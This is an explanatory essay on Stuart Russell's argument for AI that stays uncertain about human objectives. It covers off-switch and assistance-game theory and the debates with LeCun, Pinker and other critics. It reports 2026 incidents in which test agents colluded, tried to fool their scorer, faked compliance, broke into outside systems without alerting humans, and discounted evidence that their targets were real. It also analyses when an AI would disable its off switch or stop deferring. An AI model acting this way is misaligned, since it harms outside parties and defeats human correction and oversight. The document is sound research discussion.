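# Stuart Russell's case for AI that is uncertain about human objectives

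## Why Russell thinks fixed objectives are dangerous, and why others disagree

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a prominent critic of his field's usual approach, which is to give a machine an objective and have it pursue that objective as well as it can. Russell argues that this approach becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, because nobody can write down everything that people care about. He would rather build machines that serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are.

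Russell and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries have used. Russell's early research was about how machines can act rationally with limited computation. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), he and Eric Wefald argued that a real machine never has time to work out the best possible action, so a theory of rational behaviour must also cover what to think about and when to stop. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016 and published *Human Compatible*, which presents his case to general readers, in 2019.

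Russell's textbook with Norvig changed along with his views. In the first three editions, they described AI as building agents that maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is and expected utility is its average weighted by probability. The designer supplied the utility function. In the fourth edition, published in 2020, they dropped the assumption that the machine knows the true objective. The machine may be uncertain what the people it works for want, and has to behave sensibly while it learns. Russell accepted some responsibility for the older account in a recorded conversation with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat…* (2020).

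### The standard model and the King Midas problem

Russell calls the older account the standard model. In its simplest form, a machine considers each available action *a*, estimates the probability P(*s* | *a*) of every outcome *s*, and picks the action with the largest sum of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*). Better learning improves the probabilities, and better planning improves the search over actions. The objective U comes from outside the machine, and neither learning nor planning corrects it.

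In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell traced this habit of thought back to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means, not ends, so a doctor does not ask whether to heal. Bernoulli added utility, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later required only that an agent's preferences be consistent. Control engineers minimise a cost function, and statisticians minimise a loss function. Russell observed that none of these disciplines' theories cover where the objective comes from or how it might change.

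Russell calls the trouble this causes the King Midas problem. In the Greek legend, Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food and drink turn to gold too. A designer can make the same mistake by giving a machine an objective that leaves something out. Because the machine compares actions by the stated objective alone, it will give up any amount of what was omitted for the smallest gain in that objective. A more capable machine finds more such trades, including ones the designer never imagined.

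The same wrong objective can do more harm when the machine pursuing it is more capable. Suppose people care equally about two things, *x* and *y*, which compete for ten units of some resource, and that their welfare is √*x* + √*y*. An even split gives about 4.47. If a machine set to maximise *x* can shift only one unit from *y* to *x*, welfare falls to about 4.45 and hardly anyone notices. If it can shift all of *y* into *x*, welfare falls to about 3.16.

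Russell argues that adding *y* to the objective doesn't solve the problem, because the list of things to add never ends. Lists of human values tend to include things people argue about, such as schools and hospitals. They leave out the colour of the sky because nobody is currently proposing to make it orange with pink stripes, though a machine that did so would upset many people. He adds that, under fairly general mathematical conditions, an optimiser will push the omitted variables to extreme values, since the freedom to do so helps it with the listed ones.

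### The recommender example

Russell's favourite present-day example is the algorithm that selects what people see on social media. Suppose a company sets it to maximise clicks. The algorithm can get more clicks by learning what a user likes and supplying it, or by gradually changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. If it learns from long-run clicks, nothing in its objective favours the first method. It can change users without any concept of a human being, because it only needs a record of what increased clicks.

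The evidence that this happens is weaker than Russell's confidence suggests. Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues showed in 2022, using simulated users, that a recommender trained for long-term engagement can shift preferences. Field experiments have mostly measured political attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not measurably change. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered feeds on X for ten days to increase or reduce hostile political content, which moved users' feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So feed order can alter attitudes somewhat, but neither experiment tested Russell's more specific claim that an engagement-maximising algorithm learns to change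 people because changed people click more.

The example is better supported as a case of a wrong objective at large scale, and it became the centre of Russell's argument with Yann LeCun.

### Why a coffee machine might resist being switched off

A wrong objective would matter less if people could always switch the machine off. Russell doubts that they can, because a machine needs to stay on to achieve its objective. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Staying switched on is the clearest example of an instrumental goal, a subgoal that an agent adopts because it helps with almost any final goal.

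Russell put the argument in mathematical form in a public Facebook thread in 2019. He used a toy Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The only reward is 1, for fetching coffee. A human may switch the agent off first, with probability *p*, but the agent has a button that disables the human. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is better for every *p* above zero, even though nothing in the model represents fear, hatred or ambition.

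The result depends on the button being reliable and without drawbacks. If pressing it has a probability *q* of ruining the errand, because people fight back or the attempt fails, then pressing yields 1 − *q*, and the agent should press only when *q* is smaller than *p*. People can disagree about whether that would be true of real machines.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose work Russell draws on, extended the reasoning to resources. Computing power, money and access help with most objectives, so a strong optimiser will tend to seek them whatever its designers asked for.

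### LeCun: nobody has to build in the drive

LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had opened the 2019 thread with an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave that drive to some social species, including ours. Orangutans are clever but largely solitary, and they show little of it. Engineers can leave the drive out of a machine.

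LeCun held that instrumental goals steer behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, and that a coffee robot's goal of surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee. He expected designers to include safeguard terms in the objective, as car makers include brakes, and to amend it when something went wrong. Societies have long shaped people's objectives through education and law, and he thought it should be easier with machines because engineers can edit the objective directly. If all that failed, he argued, a second machine built solely to stop the first would win, because specialists beat generalists. Zador added that attacking humans is risky, so it will rarely be the best plan.

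Russell replied that the coffee result follows from the model as he had defined it, and that changing the model does not refute it. He also pointed out that the alternative Zador had offered as harmless was a robot that puts an impenetrable barrier around its own off switch, which is one of the things Russell was asking to prevent.

Russell took an example about safeguards from LeCun's own comments. LeCun had written that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later dropped time spent as a criterion. Russell asked why, then answered that it was the wrong objective and that a company full of experts had given it to a system that reaches billions of people. (When he retold the story to Pinker a year later, he attributed that answer to LeCun, but in the thread it is Russell's own.) LeCun found the episode unremarkable because bad side effects had appeared and the company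 had corrected them, as happens with any technology.

Russell and LeCun are both right about Facebook, so the example doesn't settle their disagreement. Competent people did deploy a bad objective, and they were able to replace it. LeCun suggested that the remaining disagreement was over the risk of accidentally building something both badly designed and impossible to modify. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, worried that the more powerful an agent is, the more harm a mistake does and the less warning people get.

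### Pinker: intelligence is not a will to power

In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Pinker draws on Hume to object that what an agent wants is separate from how well it gets what it wants, so greater intelligence implies no particular goal. Intelligence comes with dominance in humans, he argues, because natural selection, a contest over mates and scarce resources, produced both, but artefacts have no such history. He adds that a complex system need not protect itself. His iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and a honeybee dies when it stings because its death serves the colony.

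Pinker thought the other familiar scenario, in which a machine does terrible harm as a side effect of its task, was self-refuting. He argued that even simple artefacts serve several goals at once, so car designers add brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. A machine that gave people tumours to study cancer would be stupid, in his view, and so would anyone who gave it control of the world's infrastructure without testing it. Reviewers of *Human Compatible* made the same complaint. David Leslie, in *Nature*, saw no intelligence in Russell's imagined robot that suffocates humanity to de-acidify the oceans, and Melanie Mitchell, in the *New York Times*, expected general intelligence to come with common sense. Pinker also thought worry itself was harmful, because it had already deprived the world of much nuclear power and could draw clever people away from climate change and pandemics.

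Russell replied that he knew of no serious thinker on AI catastrophe whose argument relies on machines wanting to dominate. A machine with several goals must still combine them into a single ranking of possible futures to choose between them, and that ranking can be wrong however many goals went into it. He doubted that testing would catch the error, because Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault in the arithmetic circuitry. He also said that Pinker assumed the problem away by using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish.

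The bee example supports Russell's view of self-preservation more than Pinker's, because Russell treats survival as a means, which an agent should give up whenever its own destruction would better serve its objective. The phone example is irrelevant because a phone does not choose actions by their consequences. Pinker's stronger argument is that if the world is too complicated for designers to foresee every failure, as Russell holds, it is also too complicated for a machine to outwit everyone in it. Russell granted that some scenarios are physically absurd, but argued that the fossil-fuel industry already optimises a bad objective and has outmanoeuvred the public. Pinker replied more simply that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. That seems enough to explain the case, and it involves no machine.

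Russell and Pinker differed less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Russell told Pinker he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because early warnings would lead people to impose strong restrictions. He has since grown more alarmed. In June 2026, the German news item *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) reported his warning that humanity was losing control of the technology.

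Other sceptics have argued that it is too early to worry. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the main American AI society in 2016 and reported that 92.5% of the 80 who replied thought superintelligence was more than 25 years off or impossible. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered that experts' estimates of when superintelligence will arrive cannot show that they see no danger in it.

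### What happened in 2026

The disagreement is mostly about whether capable systems adopt harmful subgoals that nobody gave them. In 2019 LeCun could fairly say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, so there was little to test. By the summer of 2026, AI companies were running agents unattended for days.

In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents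 had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Nobody had asked the agents to do this. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, and they began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 said they wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 cited a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Many gave both reasons. An AI model did the counting, and the investigators had no time to check it closely. The second reason is close to what Omohundro predicted, that agents would pursue resources useful for many ends. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but they rarely stopped for that reason, and none tried to alert a human.

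These findings count against the idea that sensible safeguards will be enough. As a safeguard, the instructions allowed only one method of solving the task, but many agents treated this rule as another obstacle and worked on ways to fake compliance. LeCun could answer that he meant terms built into the objective, not sentences in a prompt. In its report, quoted in Reece (2026), OpenAI also observed that the agents rarely gave up and that some took greater risks as they used more reasoning effort.

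In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises, after a configuration error connected the models to the internet. The company identified two faults: recklessness, a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model discounted evidence that its surroundings were real. In the worst case, clearer evidence had little effect on the model's behaviour until it was unambiguous that the surroundings were real. Another model stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

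The evidence also gives LeCun's view some support. In a simulated version of the worst case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is the kind of correction after the fact that he described, though it is still far from complete. Results were mixed for his idea of guard machines. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour, but a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe.

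This kind of recklessness is different from a drive to survive. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and in some cases a model tried to abandon the exercise. If anything, the evidence from OpenAI points away from a drive to survive. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to gather information for the others. One hesitated to throw away its remaining computing budget, then apparently went ahead. Agents that believed they could no longer pass their own task reasoned that they had little to lose, much as Pinker's bee gives up its life for the colony. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may partly explain this behavior.

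Neither investigation reproduced the coffee problem, in which an agent can see that a human may switch it off and has the means to prevent it. Many of the OpenAI agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them, apparently without warning. When Hugging Face revoked access, one of the remaining agents considered obtaining a new credential and then waited. The incidents support Russell's claim that harmful subgoals can arise without any designer choosing them, but they don't test his prediction about the off switch.

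## How uncertainty is meant to make a machine defer

Russell's alternative to the standard model is a machine that learns its objective from people. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, the idea came to him on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014. He and his Berkeley colleagues then developed it in a series of small mathematical models. In the best known, a machine that is unsure what a person wants expects to do better if it leaves that person able to switch it off.

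### Three principles

Russell proposed three principles in *Human Compatible* and repeated them in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In paraphrase:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of evidence about what they prefer.

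Russell intends these principles as guidance for designers, not as rules to program into a machine. He uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" to cover any choice between options, so typing an instruction or reaching for an off switch counts as evidence of preferences. The machine must give at least a small probability to every logically possible preference, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. The principles do not require everyone to want the same things. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell agreed that aligned machines would have to respect many belief systems and cultures, and thought this far from impossible.

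In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine cannot be sure of the state of the world or of what its actions will do. Russell finds it puzzling that most of them kept treating the objective as certain, even in problems such as recommending medical treatment, where nobody knows in advance how patients, relatives, doctors and insurers weigh the outcomes.

However, uncertainty about the objective does not by itself change how a machine behaves. Suppose a machine calculates that an action is equally likely to be worth −40 or 60 to its user. If it can never learn more, it will behave exactly as if the action were certain to be worth 10, the average. Russell's machines, by contrast, keep receiving evidence about people's preferences while they work, so they have a reason to wait for it or ask for it.

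### Why Russell now regrets the word "alignment"

In October 2026 Russell commented on OpenAI's recent decision to scrap the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. He said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* that it was about time. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, includes more of his remarks. He first used the term "alignment" for the goals of AI in 2014 and now regrets it, because people take it to mean building machines that match us perfectly and know exactly what we want. He considers that unattainable. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as a one-off process, after which people can leave the system to run by itself.

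Russell already held this position. A machine that knew exactly what people want would be the standard model with the right objective installed, which he treats in his essay as an unlikely special case. His principles are for machines that have to behave well without this knowledge.

Russell's language has changed more than his argument. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) gave his goal as AI "provably aligned" with human values. A year later he and his co-authors hoped for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along." The phrase he came to prefer, "provably beneficial," is a weaker standard. It requires a guarantee, under stated assumptions, that the machine's behaviour is good for people, which the machine might achieve while still partly ignorant of their preferences.

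### From watching people to helping them

The earliest technical part of the proposal, inverse reinforcement learning, predates the principles. Russell and Andrew Ng, later one of the sceptics, published algorithms for it in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives rewards and works out how to behave. The inverse version uses measurements of someone's behaviour over time to work out what reward function, or scoring rule, that person is optimising. Usually more than one reward function fits. One that gives every outcome the same score is consistent with any behaviour, so the machine needs a further assumption to choose among the candidates.

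*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, identifies two faults in using inverse reinforcement learning to align machines. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second fault is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act efficiently, as though no robot were watching, but a robot learns little about making coffee from watching someone do it efficiently. It would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare coffee is, and if it could ask what the steam button does.

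Their solution was to put both parties into one game, the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these ingredients:

- a set of world states *s*, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state after both have acted;
- a set of possible values for a preference parameter *θ*, which describes what the human cares about;
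- a reward function R(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; *θ*), which both players receive;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and *θ*, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

Before play begins, chance picks *θ* and only the human sees it. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, collect the same reward and observe what the other did. The robot then updates its belief about *θ* by Bayes' rule:

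new probability of *θ* ∝ old probability of *θ* × probability that a human with preferences *θ* would have acted this way

The last factor is the robot's model of the human, and the robot's conclusions can only be as good as that model.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the designer programmed neither as a goal. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but unlike an employee, the robot has no interests of its own. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's lead author, described the off-switch game and inverse reward design, both discussed below, as examples of assistance games.

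Cooperative games with private information are normally extremely hard to solve. Here the only private information is *θ*, which never changes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to reduce the game to a planning problem for a single agent. They proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about *θ*. The reduced problem can still be very difficult. The reduction also assumes that the human and robot can agree on a joint strategy beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in practice.

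### Paperclips and staples

In *Human Compatible*, Russell retells a small example from the 2016 paper, using a woman called Harriet and a robot called Robbie. Harriet wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*, where *θ* lies between 0 and 1. Robbie doesn't know *θ* and at first considers every value equally likely. Harriet moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

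If Harriet ignored Robbie, she would make two paperclips whenever *θ* was above 0.5. Suppose *θ* is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her, slightly more than the 1 she would get from one of each. But Robbie would conclude that *θ* was between 0.5 and 1, take the average, 0.75, and make 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to her, less than the 50 she would get from 50 of each.

Harriet does better by treating her move as a message to Robbie. If Robbie reads two paperclips as a request for 90 more, making them gets her 2*θ* + 90*θ* = 92*θ*. If it reads one of each as a request for 50 of each, making those gets her 1 + 50 = 51. So she should make two paperclips only when *θ* is above 51/92, about 0.554. Similarly, she should make two staples only when *θ* is below 41/92, about 0.446, and one of each in between. Robbie's reading is then correct. After seeing two paperclips, it estimates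 *θ* at about 0.78 on average, so its best choice is to make 90 paperclips. After seeing one of each, it estimates *θ* at 0.5, so its best choice is to make 50 of each. At *θ* = 0.52, by making one of each instead of two paperclips, Harriet gives up 0.04 on her own move and gains 3.2 on Robbie's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. A demonstrator that maximised its own reward went to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. When the demonstrator chose its route to be informative, it visited both good areas, and the robot learned more on every measure. The result supports the claim that people *should* teach this way, but because both demonstrators were algorithms, it isn't evidence that people do.

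### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to the coffee problem. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, but it doesn't know *U*. It has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of *U*. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of *U*, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0. The human and the robot receive the same payoff.

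*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out in full a numerical example from *Human Compatible*. Robbie, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book its owner, Harriet, into an expensive hotel. Robbie thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Harriet, with every value equally likely.

- **Book at once.** The average of −40 and 60 is 10, so Robbie expects 10.
- **Switch off.** This is worth 0.
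- **Propose it and wait.** There is a 60% chance that the booking is good for Harriet, and the average value in that case is 30. There is a 40% chance that it is bad, and then she says no and the payoff is 0. Robbie expects 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Waiting is worth 8 more than booking at once. The whole gain comes from Harriet being able to stop a bad booking. There is a 40% chance that the booking is bad, and a bad booking would leave her worse off by 20 on average.

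The general result is the paper's Theorem 1. It assumes that the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when *U* is at least zero. Then proposing and waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to its being negative. The size of the advantage, Δ, is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

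where E stands for an average and P for a probability. The left-hand quantity is what waiting gains over switching off, and the right-hand one is what it gains over acting. For the hotel they are 18 and 8, so Δ is 8.

The theorem resembles one about the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Someone choosing between actions can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence first, provided they maximise expected utility and are sure to update their beliefs correctly. At worst they will choose what they would have chosen anyway. In the off-switch game, Harriet's decision is the free evidence, because Robbie learns from it whether *U* is positive or negative.

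To defer, the machine has to be uncertain about what the person wants, and it has to treat what she does as evidence about it. Suppose Robbie is uncertain about *U* but regards the off switch as a random hazard, like lightning. If Harriet's approval has a fixed probability *p* that is unrelated to *U*, waiting is worth only 10*p*, and Robbie should book at once. Now suppose Robbie is certain that the booking is worth 10. Harriet can teach it nothing, and any chance that she will refuse is a pure loss. The coffee robot in Russell's Facebook argument is in this position.

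The incentive to defer shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. In one of Neth's variations, Robbie thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that Harriet will like the hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and waiting has an expected value of 40.5. Robbie still defers, but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

### When people make mistakes

Real people sometimes refuse things that would be good for them and approve things that would not. The hotel example can be extended to estimate how often Harriet can be wrong before Robbie does better by not asking her, though neither the book nor the paper does this. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. Robbie then expects to gain 18 × (1 − *e*) from good bookings she approves and to lose 8*e* on bad bookings she approves by mistake. Waiting is worth 18 − 26*e*, which is more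 than the 10 he expects from booking at once only if *e* is below 8/26, or about 31%.

That is a generous margin, but a machine that is fairly sure its action is good will defer only to someone who almost never errs. For the more confident Robbie, with values from −10 to 90, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, which is better than acting at once only if Harriet is wrong less than about 1.2% of the time.

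Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference should sometimes fail. They imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. For more ordinary cases they assume that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The human lets the action go ahead with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

where β measures how unreliable she is. When β is close to zero she almost always decides correctly, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin.

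Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive to wait when its belief about *U* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[dπ/d*U*] − |μ| × P(correction)

The derivative dπ/d*U* is the human's responsiveness, meaning how much more likely she is to allow the action when it becomes slightly better for her. A correction is when she overrules the action the robot would have taken on its own best guess. The subtracted term is the loss her interference would cause if it were random, and the other term is the value of the information in it. The robot should wait when the value of the information is greater than the loss.

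Suppose Harriet never errs and Robbie's belief is normally distributed, with the same mean (10) and standard deviation (about 28.9) as in the original hotel example. Subtracting the interference term, about 3.6, from the information term, about 10.8, shows that Robbie gains about 7.2 by waiting, close to the original gain of 8. If the mean rises to 40 and the standard deviation stays the same, the interference term is about 3.3 and the information term about 4.4, so the gain falls to about 1.1.

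Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making machines as uncertain as possible. They modelled a designer who builds a robot for customers with varying tastes, where the robot gets a noisy signal of what each customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose. This made it less valuable, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Russell's proposal therefore needs machines whose uncertainty is accurate, which are harder to build than machines that are merely unsure.

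### Treating a written objective as evidence

Designers will no doubt keep writing objectives for machines, and Russell's approach can use them. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, again including Russell, proposed that a robot should treat a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. People interpret one another in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually infer that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all".

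"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that must cross a landscape to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects it to meet dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. She never thinks about lava, which the robot then meets.

In the model, a reward function is a list of weights *w*, one for each feature of the landscape. A route's reward is the sum of each weight times the amount of that feature on the route. Alice's true weights are *w*\*, but she writes down *w̃*. The key assumption is that she is likely to write weights that produce good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she was thinking of. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that a robot following *w̃* would meet in that training environment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate *w* is what she really wanted:

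P(*w* | *w̃*, training environment) ∝ exp(β *w* · φ̃) / Z(*w*) × P(*w*)

P(*w*) is the robot's prior. Here β is larger the better Alice is at designing rewards, which differs from its meaning in the off-switch game. Z(*w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward function she might have written, so a candidate does not become more probable by making all of them score well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, makes explicit that the robot has to know what those alternatives were and how each would have made it behave.

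The training environment contains no lava, so the amount of lava in φ̃ is zero, and the same is true for every reward function Alice could have written. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero wherever it appears in the formula. The robot learns a good deal about dirt and grass, but its estimate of the weight on lava stays at the prior, even if Alice's written reward treats lava as harmless.

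A robot that is unsure about lava won't necessarily avoid it. If the robot maximised expected reward, it would reduce its uncertainty to a single average, as it would if it could get no more evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot cautious by having it sample reward functions that fitted the evidence and choose the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample.

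They tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally drove through lava in its path, while the cautious robot reliably went around it. The cautious robot did so even in a harder version where it had no direct sensor reading for lava, only 50 raw measurements for each square of the map. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify every square as grass, dirt or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

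In his essay, Russell concludes more broadly from related work that a robot will generally avoid changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know. This gives him an answer to the problem of the orange sky, because a machine built on his principles would leave the sky alone without evidence that people wanted it changed.

The same caution would make the robot on the test maps avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoided lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot could solve this by asking its designer. They also noted that the reward functions the robot considers must include the true one, or something close to it. Asking would not help if they did not. For instance, if the robot saw each kind of terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, there might be no set of weights on those colours that came close to what Alice wanted.

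## Whether the deference lasts and whether such machines can be built

The off-switch theorems assume a machine that is unsure what people want and learns from their decisions. Critics argue that this uncertainty may disappear or be misplaced, and that people may know too little to decide well. Others doubt that anyone can compute what an assistance game requires, or build a modern AI system that plays one.

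### What happens when the machine has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deference based on uncertainty is temporary. His objection, the *Problem of fully updated deference*, concerns a machine that accepts correction because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. Such a machine would do better to observe people than to obey them, and once it had learned everything they could teach it, it would have no reason to defer.

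This would be harmless if the machine had learned the right thing, but it could stop learning while it is still wrong. A blog post about the dispute, Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), describes a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. However often people corrected it about the colour, it would still plan to make the paperclips.

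The same thing can happen to Robbie, the robot that is deciding whether to book Harriet a hotel. Suppose its designers never considered that she might dislike the hotel, so Robbie thinks the booking is worth between 10 and 60 to her. Booking at once has an expected value of 35, and asking her first can only lower this. If Harriet refuses, Robbie has to conclude that she made a mistake. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that designers' errors of this kind can remove a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He wanted shutdown to depend on something smaller than getting a whole prior right, such as one verified component working correctly.

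Russell's answer is to keep the prior broad. If Robbie gives even a small probability to values below zero, Harriet's refusals can raise that probability. But a broad prior over preferences does not correct a wrong model of behaviour. If Robbie believes that Harriet refuses things at random, it will learn nothing from her refusals. It also cannot simply learn how she makes decisions while learning what she wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot reveal both, because the same choice could come from a sensible person with one set of preferences or a confused person with another.

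In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Russell and two co-authors proved that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order literally. They also found that the robot performs worse if its model omits things people care about or is wrong about how rational they are. They suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience and look for signs that their model is wrong.

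Neth argues that deference can fail even when the machine's model is accurate. If Robbie is already 90% sure that Harriet will like the hotel, an error rate above about 1.2% stops it from asking. The errors could come from a bad phone line, a lie or self-deception.

The same example shows how learning from people differs from deferring to them. If 2% of answers are misleading, deferring is worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. Robbie would lose nothing by listening to Harriet's answer first, but it would then book the hotel whatever she said. The theorem about the value of information therefore gives a machine a reason to listen to people, but not necessarily to obey them.

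Even a machine's reason to listen depends on how it makes decisions. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to see evidence that could mislead it. A real machine also cannot easily be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, as the theorem requires, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth sees a dilemma for Russell's goal of provably beneficial AI, because assumptions strong enough to allow a proof may not hold for real machines, and weaker assumptions that hold more widely prove little.

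Neth doesn't show that such failures would be common, and a less confident machine would tolerate many more errors. His more damaging point is that if people's answers can mislead the machine, their safety depends on someone writing down a reasonable prior. That may be just as hard as writing down the right objective, and the off-switch game was supposed to protect people who cannot do that.

### When the machine knows things that people don't

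In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, drops this assumption. It shows that a machine may then bypass its off switch even when it shares the goals of a perfectly rational human.

In one of their examples, an assistant has obtained some code to delete files from a woman's computer. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

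| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks first. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The overall average is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code then earns 3 or −1. When the assistant asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0, which earns 0, and agrees on version 2.0, which earns 5. The average over the four cases is 7/4, the best any pair of strategies can achieve.

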